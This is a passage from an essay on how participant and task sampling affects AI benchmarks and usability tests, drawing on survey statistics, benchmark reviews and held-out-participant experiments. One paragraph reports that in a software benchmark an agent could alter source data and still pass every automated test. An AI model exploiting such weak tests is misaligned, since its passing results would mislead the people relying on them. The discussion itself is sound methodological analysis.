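The best-known contrary result comes from Spool and Schroeder, who in 2001 reported tests of four websites with 49 users. Perfetti, in *Eight is Not Enough*, describes one of these tests, in which 18 people who regularly bought music online shopped for CDs of their own choice. They met 247 obstacles. The first five users had revealed only 35% of the problems, and serious new ones were still appearing near the end. Perfetti thinks the result differed because earlier studies had tested software that allowed only a few activities, while these shoppers all wanted different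 products and approached the site in different ways. People also bring their own goals to a chatbot, so testing a chatbot is probably more like testing the music site than testing a calendar program.

*Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003) tested 60 users and then drew random smaller groups from them. According to *The Science of Usability Testing* (Fox, 2015), the software was a weekly time sheet, and the average group of five found 85% of the problems, as the rule predicts. But individual groups of five found anywhere from 55% to 99%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of twenty found 95%. A team that runs one test can't tell from the result whether its group found nearly all the problems or only about half.

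The rule spread despite these objections. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2013), in *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption*, examined fifty later works that cited the 1993 paper and found that 31 had simply adopted the assumption, often while acknowledging its limits. Nine of the eleven works from outside human-computer interaction adopted it.

The five-user rule is defensible if stated narrowly. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* restates it to say that five users will reveal about 85% of the problems that affect at least 31% of users, on the tasks tested. This version doesn't cover rarer problems or other tasks, but it is still useful to a designer, who wants to fix the common faults first.

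In *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026), seven people tried a chatbot that recommends laptops. The researchers said they wanted to find the main problems, not to estimate how often each occurs. A small sample can be enough for that, because even one confused user shows that an explanation can confuse people. The study found seven problems, the most serious of which concerned the chatbot's explanation of its rankings.

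A benchmark score is usually a rate or an average, which takes more participants to estimate than finding problems does. If one of five participants fails a task, the 95% interval for the failure rate among users runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Fox recommends five to ten people per user group for finding problems and twenty to thirty for quantitative comparisons. Hu and colleagues used their six programmers to calibrate a measure of effort, so the five-user rule does little to justify their sample size.

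### When participants are too alike

If the people in a pool resemble one another, the differences between users will look smaller than they are. Statisticians call this restricted range, and it also lowers the reliability of the scores.

A hypothetical test measures how well individuals work with a chatbot. Across all users, true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the measurement error for each person has a standard deviation of 10 points. The test's reliability (real variance over total variance) is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. If only experienced programmers take the test, and their true rates have a standard deviation of just 5 points, the measurement error is still 10 points. Reliability then falls to 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, and a ranking of the programmers would mostly reflect luck.

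Correlations shrink for the same reason. If experience with chatbots correlates at 0.6 with success among all users, and a pool has half their spread of experience, the correlation within the pool will be about 0.35 (assuming a straight-line relationship with equal scatter throughout). A weak correlation in a narrow pool is therefore poor evidence that experience doesn't matter.

Restricted range can also reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose that the terse system A and the step-by-step system B have these success rates:

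| Users | Success with A | Success with B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 85% | A, by 5 points |
| Beginners | 50% | 70% | B, by 20 points |
| Equal numbers of both | 70% | 77.5% | B, by 7.5 points |

A benchmark with only experts would put A ahead. The experts would also largely agree with one another, so the estimated system-by-participant interaction would be small and the interval around the five-point gap would be narrow.

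A small sample, even a random one, gives a poor estimate of how much people differ. With six participants whose scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.62 to 2.45 times the observed one. With fifty, it would run from 0.84 to 1.25 times. In the terminal study, the six completion rates have a standard deviation of 11.6 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 7 to 28 points. A value near the upper end would fit the bell-curve assumption poorly, since a completion rate can't exceed 100%.

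A small pilot makes it hard to choose the size of a larger study. The number of participants needed for a given precision depends on the participant variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. With six people in the pilot, the true variance could range from 0.39 to 6 times the observed variance. If the pilot suggests that forty people would be enough, the larger study could need from 16 to 240.

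### How selection produces error

The calculations so far assume random draws, but people rarely enter a benchmark by lottery. They answer an advertisement or know the researchers, and a software developer may decline a study that would mean working without AI. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error that results. If $\bar{Y}_n$ is the average in a sample of $n$ people and $\bar{Y}_N$ is the average in the population of $N$ people from which they came, then

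$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

- $\rho$ is the *data defect correlation*: the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the sample and having a high value of $Y$. It is positive if people with high values are more likely to take part. Under random sampling it averages zero.
- $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, $n/N$. The square root falls to zero as the sample approaches the whole population.
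- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $Y$ in the population. If everyone had the same value, one person would be enough.

The identity holds for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded values are correct.

The clinic with the booking chatbot makes the terms concrete. Suppose that it has 10,000 patients, of whom 70% would succeed, as before, so $\sigma$ is 0.458. It recruits volunteers through a message inside the chatbot. Patients who get on well with the chatbot are more likely to see the message and reply, and the clinic ends up with 352 people who succeed and 48 who fail. Its estimate is 88%, which is 18 points too high. Here $f$ is 0.04, the square root is 4.90, and $\rho$ is 0.08:

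$$0.08 \times 4.90 \times 0.458 = 0.18$$

A random sample of only six or seven patients would also have a typical error of 18 points, so these 400 volunteers are no more informative than that, even though most researchers would call a correlation of 0.08 negligible.

Suppose ten such clinics put up the same message and recruit 4,000 volunteers from 100,000 patients. If patients respond as before, $\rho$, $f$ and $\sigma$ are unchanged, so the error is still 18 points. But the usual 95% margin shrinks from about 3 points to 1. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, because more data make us more confident in an estimate that is still wrong.

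A small pool of volunteers has both bias and chance error. With six people recruited by the same message, chance would typically add about 13 points of error to the 18-point bias.

Meng calculates that if the correlation $\rho$ between responding and the answer being measured is 0.05, data on half of a large population are no more accurate than a random sample of 400 people. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates from a large survey that the correlation between responding and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005. At that level, answers from 2.3 million eligible voters, 1% of the total, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

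Researchers cannot estimate $\rho$ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part, and measuring a correlation with taking part requires information about people who did not. That information has to come from outside the sample, as an election result does for a poll. Benchmark teams seldom have such information, because hardly anyone knows how all of a system's users would perform on a set of tasks. The identity also applies only to samples from within the target population. If a clinic tests its programmers instead of its patients, the error is the difference between the two groups plus chance variation.

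### A quarter of a million answers a week

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys of American adults with an outside source, the official count of people who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Answers per round | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 points |
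| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4.2 points |

Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's April estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The survey's confidence intervals were too narrow to see on the paper's graph. The Axios-Ipsos intervals were much wider and contained the official figure in ten of eleven rounds.

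The surveys differed in how they found people. Facebook invited its active users, and the Census Bureau contacted households for which it had a mobile number or email address. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. No single step explains the difference in accuracy. When the researchers removed the offline members from one Axios-Ipsos round, the estimate rose by only half a point. Reweighting was not enough either, because the Census Bureau's Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than ten points in late May.

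A biased sample can distort comparisons as well as overall levels. In March 2021, the two large surveys' rankings of the states by vaccine uptake barely agreed with the official ranking, with rank correlations of 0.31 for Facebook and 0.26 for the Household Pulse. By May these had improved to 0.78 and 0.74. Both surveys also overestimated how fast uptake was rising. A benchmark that gives two systems to the same people has an advantage over these surveys, because the participants' general level cancels when the systems are compared. But selection can still distort the gap between the systems if it favours people who suit one of them.

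*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply from researchers involved in the Facebook survey, objects that Meng's framework does not separate sampling bias from other survey errors, and that a growing $\rho$ need not mean the sampling got worse. Bradley and colleagues accept the second point. They also calculate $\rho$ from the total error, which includes any effect of question wording. The objection therefore weakens the claim that selection caused all of the error, but it does not change the 17-point gap between the survey and the official count.

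Other studies have also found larger errors in larger samples. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India. Errors averaged 37% in the survey with a median of 25,000 respondents and 14% in the one with 2,700. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a poll for the 2024 US election. The poll's estimates of Donald Trump's vote missed by more than ten standard errors in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas, while the results in small states such as Vermont fell within the poll's intervals.

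Small surveys can be just as inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the official vaccination figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* covers 34 German surveys of adults under 60. Of these, 24 significantly overestimated the vaccination rate and five significantly underestimated it. The median error was 9.8 points.

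## Surveys of published benchmarks: whose work and which tasks they sample

No official count exists for benchmarks like the one that exposed the errors in the vaccine surveys, so researchers read many benchmark papers and record where the tasks came from and what the papers disclose about their participants. Some then compare the results with data on the wider world, such as employment statistics.

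### How 445 benchmarks chose their tasks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The researchers started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and 29 experts rejected another 77. When the researchers checked the automatic screening on 50 papers, it had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review.

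One expert read each paper and answered a long questionnaire about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its conclusions. A second expert independently did the same for 46 randomly chosen papers. The two agreed 68% of the time on average, but only 38% of the time on how the tasks had been chosen and 32% on how realistic they were. The percentages on those two subjects, which matter most here, are therefore rough.

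Many papers combined several ways of choosing tasks:

| How the authors chose tasks | Used at all | Used exclusively |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and pick some to cover it | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| Criterion: filter a larger collection by fixed rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Random: draw by chance from a defined set | 17.1% | 7.0% |
| Convenience: take a dataset that was easy to get | 27.0% or 39.3% | 12.3% |

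The convenience row has two totals because the paper is inconsistent. In its results section, 12.3% of benchmarks use only convenience samples and "another 27.0%" use them in part, for a total of 39.3%, but in its recommendations the total is 27.0%.

Convenience samples can mislead subtly. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Random sampling would avoid this problem if the defined set of questions included larger numbers. The usual confidence interval for generalised accuracy also assumes random sampling, but only about one in six benchmarks used any.

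Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. Artificial tasks, such as answering questions about what each speaker in a fictional conversation believes, appeared in 40.7% of the benchmarks and were the only kind in 28.5%. The rest fell in between, with exam-style questions or real shopping requests carried out on a mock website.

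The paper also reports that 31.2% of benchmarks included a comparison with a more realistic setting. However, its appendix counts only 23 answers recording such a comparison, for example between a medical exam and helping doctors in practice. Another 119 answers recorded that the benchmark was realistic in itself.

16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other 84%, the analysis doesn't show whether a gap between two models is larger than chance would produce, even for the tasks alone.

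The review contains much less information about people. It found that authors wrote new tasks by hand for 43.3% of the benchmarks, that 32.4% had a human score for comparison and that 13.0% used human ratings. But the questionnaire had no question about how many people were involved or who they were. The review also found that 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks, so the choices of one small group of writers can affect several later benchmarks that appear to be independent.

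The 445 papers give an incomplete picture of the benchmarks that matter, because the review leaves out those that companies release without peer review and gives obscure benchmarks the same weight as famous ones.

### Benchmarks and the job market

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with the US labour market. AI agents are systems that carry out work in several steps by using tools such as a web browser.

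The comparison relies on O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and the work people do in them. The researchers used it to build two sets of categories, one of 23 job families, such as legal or management occupations, and one of 41 skills, such as getting information. They gave a language model each task's instructions and asked it to list every category that applied. Human checkers agreed with its choices about nine times in ten. The researchers then compared the number of tasks in each category with official figures for employment and pay.

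To save money, the survey mapped only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks. It sampled the larger benchmarks in small batches until new batches added few new categories, stopping at 300 tasks for most of those benchmarks. Three benchmarks (ColBench, WorkArena and WebShop) account for 68% of all the tasks but only 14% of the sample, so the results reflect those three much less than a count of every task would.

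Wang and colleagues found benchmark tasks "overwhelmingly concentrated" in computer and mathematical work, mainly programming. They put this job family at 7.6% of US employment. Eight of the 43 benchmarks are specifically about software engineering and supply a quarter of the sampled tasks. Tasks from the other 35 can also fall into this job family.

Other kinds of office work hardly appear, though much of it also happens on a computer:

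| Job family | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column shows shares of 19,179 examples. There are more examples than sampled tasks, presumably because one task can belong to several job families. By these figures, all of legal work has roughly 60 examples across 43 benchmarks.

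Benchmark coverage of skills is similarly uneven. Benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which together make up about 5% of employment when the researchers weight each skill by its importance in each job. Most jobs involve dealing with other people, but benchmarks rarely test it.

A benchmark with many tasks can still cover few kinds of work. WebShop's 12,251 shopping tasks cover 8.7% of the job categories, while the 220 tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional assignments, cover 47.8%.

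### What an occupation label leaves out

A match between a task and an occupation shows only that the task is relevant to that occupation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many benchmark tasks are simplified versions of the work they stand for.

In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) sort work into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis and record-keeping. They argue that an occupation is the wrong unit for describing what a benchmark covers. Each occupation combines many activities with different standards of competence, so a benchmark can test a small part of a profession and still carry the profession's name. The same task can also be part of different jobs. Someone who compiles a table of figures from a set of reports might be finishing an analysis or checking someone else's during an audit.

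An occupation map would count a task as covered if it resembles real work, even when its score measures only part of that work. In one task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, an agent has to upload a list of users to a storage service. Six automatic tests check that the agent's program runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the file with the original list. Hua and colleagues examined all 25 public tasks of this type and found that in 13, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test.

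An occupation map also doesn't show who the participants were. If two lawyers from the same firm wrote 500 legal tasks, the legal gap on Wang and colleagues' map would largely disappear, but the tasks would still reflect one firm's clients and habits. The map leaves out pupils doing homework and patients trying to understand a diagnosis, because O\*NET describes paid work in the United States.

### What people ask chatbots

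Usage logs include such people if they already use AI. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, classified a large sample of messages from consumer accounts. About 4% of the messages concerned computer programming, and more than 70% were unrelated to work. These results make the agent benchmarks look even less typical of everyday use than the employment figures do.

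Another company's logs show a different mix of tasks. Anthropic's *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) sorted conversations with its Claude models by the same O\*NET categories that Wang and colleagues used. Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for about 37%. The two studies counted different things, since one classified all messages and the other matched conversations to occupational tasks, but a gap this large probably also reflects different users. A benchmark with many programming tasks may represent one company's customers fairly well and another's poorly. Both studies are more than a year old, and the mix may have changed since.

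The logs also have gaps. OpenAI's study left out business accounts, people who gave their age as under 18 and people who had refused to let the company train on their conversations. Collections that outside researchers can inspect are selective in other ways. WildChat, one of the largest, gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT on a website popular with software developers. The coding logs described earlier are even narrower because they cover only certain groups of developers.

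A benchmark that takes its tasks from chatbot logs misses people who have never tried a chatbot and includes little from those who tried one and gave up. The people who remain tend to ask for things the system already does well. Someone who got poor legal advice from a chatbot last year may not ask again, so legal questions can be rare in the logs even if many people need help with them.

### What papers disclose about participants

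Two surveys from June 2026 suggest that papers in language research often do not describe their pool of participants. A description would let readers allow for an unusual pool.

Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, studied papers in which people judge long pieces of machine-written text, such as summaries, stories or dialogue. From 9,172 conference papers they identified 1,891 that seemed to fit, sampled 356 from 2024 and 2025, and fully analysed the 284 that did fit. They checked each paper for 20 details a reader would need to repeat the evaluation. They were lenient, giving a paper credit for any information about a detail, however vague.

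Half of the papers reported seven details or fewer, and none reported all 20. The results that concern participants and uncertainty were as follows:

| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Any background information about raters | 71% |
| Where the researchers recruited raters (platform) | 35% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
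| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |
| A calculation of how large a sample the study needed | 0% |

The papers that gave their numbers of raters and texts typically had three raters and 170 texts. With only three raters, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to 4.30 if the claim extends to other raters. Almost no paper reported any statistics, so readers rarely see how uncertain the average is.

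Among the papers that gave some background information on their raters, half used people the authors described as experts, 31% used students and 13% used the authors themselves. Education was the most commonly reported characteristic, at 48%. Only 9% gave the raters' country of residence, so readers can seldom compare raters with users by country.

Many researchers now use such ratings to check whether an AI judge can be trusted. Half of the 284 papers used AI judges, and Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting when human ratings were the standard for checking those judges. An AI judge that agrees with three unidentified people could then score thousands of answers, which would extend those three people's preferences well beyond the original study.

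Even specialists evidently find accurate reporting hard. Mei and colleagues offer a description of their own study as a model for others. It reports 73% agreement between their coders on yes-or-no questions, but their methods section reports 81%.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, covered more papers with less human checking. They used a language model to extract details from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They analysed 2,667 exercises from these papers, in each of which people labelled, judged or wrote material under one set of instructions.

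At first sight their results contradict the other survey, because 90.4% of exercises had information about recruitment. The difference is mostly one of definition. Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted any indication of the type of participant, such as "students" or "crowdworkers", while Mei and colleagues looked for the platform that supplied them. A paper that mentions only "three graduate students" would pass the first test and fail the second. (Someone who asks colleagues down the corridor has no platform to report, so the second test can also make reporting look worse than it is.)

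Details that would help a reader judge whether participants suited the work were much rarer. Only 24.0% of exercises had information about language proficiency, and 18.7% about training. Descriptions were consistently poorer for exercises that evaluated a model's output than for those that created a dataset, even though a paper's main claim often depends on the evaluation.

The language model agreed with the researchers' final answers about 80% of the time overall, roughly as often as two human readers agreed with each other. But it agreed only 59% of the time on the type of recruitment and 53% on participants' expertise. The headline figure of 90.4% is therefore less certain than one would expect from a sample of 2,667.

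Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting improved between 2018 and 2021, but that the improvement then slowed, even though conferences introduced a reporting checklist in 2022. They caution that missing information does not prove bad practice. A team may have recruited a varied group of raters and cut the description to save space, but readers could not tell.

### Participants inherited from old experiments

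A benchmark can also use data from participants whom other researchers recruited. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can replace human participants in social science. It recreates 12 well-known experiments with agents as the participants and compares the outcomes with the published human results. One score measures whether the agents' results support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists, and another measures whether the effect is the same size.

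The human results come from 12 studies published between 1946 and 2003. Nine used students as participants, including undergraduates at Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley, Iowa and Minnesota. Another questioned people in a Manhattan park, and the summaries of the other two do not describe the participants. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that all 12 samples were Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD).

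Some of these studies were large, and the biggest had more than 2,100 participants. One asked Princeton undergraduates how comfortable they felt with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought other students were. An agent that accurately imitated retired people in Jakarta might do badly on this test because it would not resemble American students of the early 1990s.

Liu and colleagues chose classic experiments because other researchers had replicated the effects, which gives the benchmark a stable standard. This is a reasonable defence of the first score, since an effect that appears in many replications is more likely to exist elsewhere too. It is a weaker defence of the second, because agents lose marks on that score for differences in effect size, and two populations can both show an effect while differing considerably in its size.

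The best agent scored 0.53 out of 1 on the first measure and the best on the second scored 0.27, so the agents currently do not closely match even these students. The narrow pool would matter more if scores rose. A developer could then reasonably claim that an agent reproduces the classic findings, but would need data from other people before claiming that it behaves like people in general.

### Hard tasks, valuable tasks and rankings

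A benchmark can be worthwhile without resembling ordinary use. If every leading system can already write a polite email, a thousand email tasks will not distinguish between them, but problems as hard as First Proof's can. Programming also deserves special attention, as Wang and colleagues concede, because software can speed up many other kinds of work.

Even if developers reasonably prefer valuable tasks to common ones, that does not explain the present distribution very well. When Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison using total pay instead of the number of workers, management still stood out as a highly paid, largely digital field that is underrepresented in benchmarks. They suspect that convenience explains more, because programming tasks have clear instructions and a computer can check the results. They inferred this from the pattern and did not ask benchmark designers for their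 reasons.

None of these surveys shows that better sampling would change which system ranks first. Suppose that system A beats system B by 6 points on programming tasks and loses by 2 points on everything else. On a benchmark with 90% programming tasks, A leads by 5.2 points. If programming made up 7.6% of the tasks, roughly its share of US employment, B would lead by 1.4 points. B leads whenever programming makes up less than a quarter of the tasks. But if A were also ahead on everything else, even by half a point, it would lead with any mix of tasks.

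The surveys provide the proportions in this calculation but not the gaps between systems. The same is true of participants. A pool made up entirely of students may or may not rank two chatbots as a cross-section of the public would, and finding out requires data from other people on the same systems.

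## Experiments that change which people supplied the data

Researchers can test whether it matters who supplied the data. They keep the model and the kind of task the same, change who wrote the questions, made the movements or gave the ratings, and measure how much the result changes.

### Questions from unfamiliar writers

*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) reports an early experiment of this kind on three datasets that paid workers wrote.

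| Dataset | What the workers wrote | Examples | Writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice science questions | 5,457 | 84 |
| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge | 11,096 | 132 |
| MNLI | Sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither | 402,517 | 380 |

A few people wrote much of this material, including one who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA. Geva and colleagues trained BERT-base, a strong language model at the time, on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

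The first experiment added a code identifying the writer to every example. The code could help a model only if the writer's identity was related to the right answer. With it, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The CommonsenseQA gain could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The other two suggest that writers have habits connected with the answer. For example, a writer might usually make the correct option the longest.

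A model can exploit such habits without a code only if it can recognise the writer from the text. The researchers therefore trained BERT to classify each example as the work of one of the dataset's five most productive writers or as "other". They measured its performance with F1, which combines the share of a writer's examples that the model finds with the share of its attributions to that writer that are correct. The maximum is 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for the five CommonsenseQA writers and 0.8 for the most productive OpenBookQA writer. On MNLI, every score was below 0.5.

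Finally, they withheld some writers' examples from training. For each dataset, they picked five groups of five people who had each written few examples. For each group, they trained the model on everyone else's examples, tested it on the group's, and compared the result with the result on a random test set of the same size.

| Dataset | Change in accuracy with withheld writers | Groups with a drop |
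|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −23.3 to −12.4 points | 5 of 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5 to +6.5 points | 2 of 5 |
| MNLI | −4.6 to +2.5 points | 3 of 5 |

Each OpenBookQA group had written only about 45 to 130 questions, so the size of any one drop is uncertain, but all five differences were in the same direction. On CommonsenseQA, the difference varied too much between training runs (a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points) to support a general conclusion.

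When accuracy drops on a withheld writer's questions, the questions may be unfamiliar to the model or just difficult. Geva and colleagues separated these explanations for the five most productive writers in each dataset, whom they withheld one at a time. They moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the withheld writer's examples into the training set and removed the same number of other examples. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five writers on both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. It should have changed little if the questions were simply hard, so the model had done worse because it had not been trained on those writers' examples. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed, so differences between writers there mostly reflect difficulty. MNLI is far larger and depends less on its top writers, which may explain the different result.

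The researchers ran this check only on single, prolific writers, so difficulty could still explain part of the 23-point drop. The check also can't separate a writer's style from their favourite subjects, since a few extra examples would teach the model both.

BERT-base is tiny by current standards, and the 2019 figures are a poor guide to how large the effect is in current language models. Developers now usually test these models without first training them on the benchmark's own examples, so the models have less opportunity to learn one writer's habits. They can still learn those habits when someone fine-tunes them on part of a benchmark or puts sample questions by the same writers into the prompt. The 2026 evidence comes from human movement recognition, where researchers still train models on recordings of a few dozen people or fewer.

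### Participant-held-out splits

Geva and colleagues recommend that no one write both training and test examples. A split that follows this rule is a participant-held-out split.

When recordings are split at random, nearly everyone in the test set is usually also in the training set. If a random tenth of all recordings goes into the test set and one participant made ten recordings, the chance that all ten end up in the test set is one in ten billion.

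When the same people appear in the training and test sets, a model can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a watch has to tell running from cycling, and one participant wears it loosely and records mostly cycling. The model learns that a rattling watch means cycling. On a random split, this shortcut raises the test score because that person's test recordings are also mostly cycling. The model then fails when a customer with a loose strap goes for a run.

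Testing on people who also appear in the training data is still appropriate for some products, such as a watch that each owner trains personally. Li, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *IMU-Bench*, combine eight datasets of wrist movements into ten tasks. For three of these tasks, they put different recording sessions in the training and test sets, but all 82 people in the test sessions also appear in training. Excluding these people from training would have removed 31% of the training sessions. The paper therefore describes these scores as performance on new recordings of people already in the training data. In another of the datasets, 53 of the 60 activities have only one performer. Splitting that dataset by participant is impossible, because putting an activity's only performer in the test set leaves no examples of it for training.

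Li and colleagues also tested whether training a model on one movement task helped with another, and how much of the benefit depended on using the same participants for both. For example, training on body posture reduced the error in tracking a wearer's path by 20.1%, compared with an untrained model, when both tasks used the same participants. With different participants for each task, the reduction was 11.3%. Of six such gains, five shrank to roughly half their size and one became a loss. Separating the participants also left each task with a third of the data, which may explain some of the shrinkage.

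### Fifteen players of Ampe

Ampe is a Ghanaian game in which two players face each other, jump, clap and each put one leg forward as they land. *Ampe-DB* (Biney and Aboah, 2026) contains 637 short clips of 15 people playing it in 11 different pairs. A model has to identify which leg each player put forward, so there are four possible answers.

The researchers compared a model that sees the video with one that sees only the estimated positions of 33 points on each player's body. They tested both in three ways:

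- On the *fixed* split, the same players can appear in training and test clips. The collection contains some exact copies of clips, and the researchers kept all copies of a clip on the same side of the split.
- On the *pair-held-out* split, no pair in the test set appears in training, although either player may appear there with another partner.
- On the *participant-held-out* split, one player is absent from training altogether, and every test clip includes that player.

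They report the average of the F1 scores for the four answers:

| Split | Video | Body positions | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.955 | 0.957 | 0.976 |
| Pair-held-out | 0.418 | 0.811 | 0.824 |
| Participant-held-out | 0.384 | 0.839 | 0.833 |

On the fixed split, a developer would have no reason to prefer body positions to video. With an unfamiliar player, the video model loses 0.57 and the body-position model loses 0.12.

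Biney and Aboah's experiment does not separate recognition of players from the effects of clothing, background and lighting, and they don't claim that the video model memorises players. But their audit of the data shows that recognising a player would be useful. For two of the 15 players, every clip has the same one of the four possible answers, and for five others, the clips have no more than two of the answers. For these seven players, a model that recognised a face or a shirt could rule out at least half of the options without using any information about the legs.

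Only six players had clips with all four answers, so the participant-held-out scores cover only those six. The researchers also used a general-purpose video network without retraining it on the game, and they caution that other video models may perform better on new players.

The same problem can mislead a developer who is choosing between models. In an easier version of the task, the model only has to say whether the players used the same leg. The researchers decided how to combine the two models for this task by trying several weightings on a validation set, a part of the data set aside for such decisions. When they held out one particular player, ignoring body positions entirely improved the validation score by 0.03 to 0.04. On the held-out player, that choice scored 0.353, while body positions alone would have scored 0.917. Testing on new people is therefore not enough if the developer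 makes earlier decisions with data from people the model was trained on.

### Splits that fail to separate people

A participant-held-out split keeps people separate only if the records correctly identify who took part. OpenWatch, a dataset of hand gestures recorded with smartwatches, lists 50 participant numbers for its original recordings. Li and colleagues searched for identical files and found that these numbers belonged to only 43 people. In the original split, one person was in the training set as participant 46 and in the test set as participant 48.

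Every model they trained recognised this copied person's gestures best, with 88% to 100% accuracy, compared with 38% to 88% for the other five people in the test set. But the copy supplied only 8 of the 99 test clips, and removing it changed the overall scores by just 0.01 to 0.02. The error therefore had little effect on this benchmark's results, though it would have mattered more if the copied person had supplied a third of the test set.

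A 2021 study by Liu and Szirányi is a more serious case. Their system recognises ten gestures that people on the ground could make to a rescue drone, and it scored over 99%. Varga (2026) points out in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* that all the recordings came from six people and that the researchers put a random 10% of the data in the test set. All six people were therefore almost certainly in both the training and test sets. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so many test frames probably had a near-copy in the training data.

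Varga bases this argument on the published description, error table and learning curves. For example, the system did slightly better on the test data than on the training data, which would be odd if the test had involved new people. Varga argues convincingly that the 99% score measures recognition of new frames from six people already in the training data. Varga does not estimate how far the score would fall with new people, and the Ampe results suggest that this could depend heavily on the model. The drone system uses body positions, which held up fairly well in the Ampe results. But the people it is meant to help rescue will not be in its training data, and the study has not tested it on such people.

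In a follow-up, Varga (*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, 2026) gave the drone paper to six language models, and all six identified the same flaw. Their agreement is only weak extra evidence, because the prompt asked whether the results were free from data leakage, meaning test information reaching the training data. It still suggests that a reader could use such a model to check a paper's split between training and test data. The error is common enough to be worth checking for. Varga cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that counted at least 294 papers, across 17 disciplines, with some form of data leakage.

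### Held-out scores from very few people

Holding people out of training removes a bias, but it often leaves few people in the test set. Two of the activity datasets in *IMU-Bench* have only two test participants each. One pair supplied 2,661 short stretches of recording, but for a claim about people in general, the sample size is still two. The multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is then 12.7 instead of the 1.96 used for large samples.

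The OpenWatch data show how much can depend on the choice of people. Li and colleagues adapted the same model to the gestures in two ways, either by training only a small final layer or by adjusting the whole model:

| Split | People in the test set | Final layer only | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the copied participant | 6 | 57.0% | 64.7% |
| Corrected | 5 | 64.7% | 54.2% |

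Adjusting the whole model looks 7.7 points better with the original split but 10.5 points worse with the corrected one. The copied participant accounts for only one or two points of that change. The rest must come from which other people were in the training and test sets, or from chance in training. Neither result is a good basis for choosing a method.

The six held-out players' Ampe scores have a standard deviation of 0.117 with video and 0.108 with body positions. With the multiplier of 2.57 for six people, the 95% intervals run from 0.26 to 0.51 for video and from 0.73 to 0.95 for body positions. These intervals are approximate, since the players share clips and the six tests share most of their training data, but they are far apart. On the same-leg version of the task, which had eight eligible players, the intervals are 0.30 to 0.64 for video and 0.51 to 0.84 for body positions. These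 overlap, so the advantage of body positions is much less certain there.

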